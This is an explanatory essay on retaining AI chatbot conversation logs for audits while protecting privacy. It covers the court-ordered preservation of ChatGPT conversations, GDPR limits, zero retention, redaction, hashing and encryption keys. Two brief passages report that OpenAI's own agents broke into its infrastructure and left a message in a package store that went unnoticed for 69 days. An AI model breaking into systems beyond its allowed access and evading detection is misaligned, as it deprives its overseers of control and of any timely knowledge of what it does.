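The people in those 20 million conversations had no part in the dispute. A log detailed enough to reconstruct a decision contains personal and confidential data, and the company that keeps it can't fully control who reads it later. A court can order the company to hand it over, police can get a warrant for it, and intruders can steal it. OpenAI calls itself one of the most targeted organisations in the world, and in July 2026 its own agents broke into its infrastructure. Insiders are also a concern. Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

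The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has two rules that limit such stores. *Data minimisation* restricts an organisation to the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. *Storage limitation* forbids it to keep data that identifies people for longer than that purpose requires. Neither rule prohibits an audit trail. A bank can state that it keeps messages and summaries to handle complaints, and keep them for as long as customers can realistically complain. It would struggle to justify keeping every conversation for ten years in case one proved useful.

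Deletion can also hurt the person the data describes. The GDPR therefore lets people require a company to keep data it no longer needs if they need it for a legal claim. The customer with the frozen account could use that right if she acted before the bank deleted her message.

Under a *zero data retention* contract, the provider never stores the prompts or the answers. Lightcap says that the 2025 order did not affect OpenAI's customers with such contracts, because there was nothing to preserve. If the bank's summariser had run on those terms, the vendor could not have told anyone what its model returned at 09:14:02. The investigator could still have found the lost "not" if the bank's own software had saved the message and the summary. If the bank had assumed that the vendor kept copies, the investigator would have had a fraud score of 0.83 and no text to explain it. Zero retention at the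 vendor therefore allows an audit trail only if the customer keeps one. A bank that signs such a contract should decide at the same time which of its own systems will save the text.

### Redaction

OpenAI delivered the 20 million conversations on 15 December 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. Wang put this at over a thousand per conversation and called the result "unusable". She also called it "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo the work quickly and redact less (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says*). OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on 22 January.

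News articles are full of names, places and dates. A tool that strips these from a conversation will also strip them from any article that ChatGPT reproduced in it, and the publishers were looking for that text. Consistent placeholders lose less information. If every mention of the landlord becomes "Person 1", an investigator can still follow what the customer said about him. Somebody still has to check the result against a few originals, because a tool that removes amounts of money would have hidden the €2,400 deposit.

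### One conversation, kept only as a hash

A company can delete the text and keep only its hash. In a hypothetical example, a customer asks her bank's chatbot whether she can cancel her home insurance without a fee. It answers, "Yes, until 30 June." She cancels on 20 June, and the bank charges her €90 because the period for free cancellation had ended in May.

The bank has kept the time, the model version and a hash of the conversation. It added a random value before hashing so that outsiders can't work out the text by guessing. It gave the customer that value with her copy. An outside witness has held the hash since that day.

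| What the investigator has | What the hash shows |
|---|---|
| The customer's exact copy | It matches, so this is the conversation the bank logged |
| Her copy with one character changed | It doesn't match, but nobody can tell which character changed or why |
| A different version supplied by the bank | It doesn't match, so this is not the conversation the bank logged |
| No copy | The bank logged some conversation at that time, with unknown content |

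In the first case the customer can prove what the chatbot told her, although the bank no longer has the text. In the last case the investigator might still recover the date by guessing. If he has the random value and knows every other word, he can try each of 365 dates in the conversation, hash each version and look for a match. The bank can prevent this by destroying the random value, but then even an exact copy of the conversation can't serve as proof.

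The bank can't search its hashes for "30 June" to find other people the chatbot misled. Hashes wouldn't have helped the publishers either, because two conversations containing the same article have different hashes if the text around it differs.

### Separate keys and restricted access

The bank can keep the whole text of each conversation and encrypt it with a separate key held by an outside custodian. The bank's staff then can't browse the conversations, and the custodian can release one key when one customer complains. Destroying a key also makes the conversation unreadable in every backup. However, an investigator can't search across cases without decrypting all of them, and depends on a custodian who may be slow or may lose a key.

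OpenAI plans to go further by encrypting messages on the user's device, so that even OpenAI can't read them. This would protect users from both courts and intruders, but only the user could then supply the messages as evidence. That works when the user is a victim, but a suspect is unlikely to hand over incriminating messages.

Tiered access allows only a few people to read the text. OpenAI says that a small, audited legal and security team can reach the conversations it set aside, and that on the publishers' side only outside lawyers and their consultants may read the sample. The drawbacks of such limits showed most clearly with the training data, which the publishers had to inspect on OpenAI's laptops in a single room in San Francisco. The publishers said that they had nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and that OpenAI's engineers later erased the programs and search results stored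 on one of the machines. An investigator working on the other side's equipment needs at least the right to install software and to keep a protected copy of the results.

### Short retention, with a hold after an incident

The easiest protection is to delete the text early by default and suspend deletion when something goes wrong. OpenAI's 30-day retention period would have been long enough for the customer with the frozen account, who complained within about a week. The hold on deletion should cover everything linked to her case number, including the model version and settings, but not other customers' conversations. The arrangement for the roughly 90 web domains is a hold of this kind, and it exposes far fewer people than the May 2025 order did.

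A hold works only if someone starts it in time. Wang's order came more than 16 months after the Times sued, and each side blames the other for the delay. The publishers cite a January 2024 letter asking OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output. OpenAI replies that it explained its deletion policy in February 2024 and that the Times didn't object until December. Nobody seems to have preserved the sample when the parties chose it either, since OpenAI had to replace deleted conversations.

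Some incidents also stay hidden longer than the retention period. OpenAI's agents left their first message in the package store on 12 May 2026, but the company did not link its agents to Hugging Face until 20 July, 69 days later. Deleting everything after 30 days would have destroyed the earliest evidence before anyone knew it mattered.

A company can reduce that risk by starting the hold itself whenever a system does something that could seriously hurt a person. The bank might keep ordinary summaries for 30 days and those behind a frozen account for several years. But to judge whether the summariser treats customers with frozen accounts differently, it would also need summaries of customers whose accounts stayed open. It could keep a small random sample of those for longer than 30 days, with names replaced, which would reduce the privacy of a few people instead of everyone.
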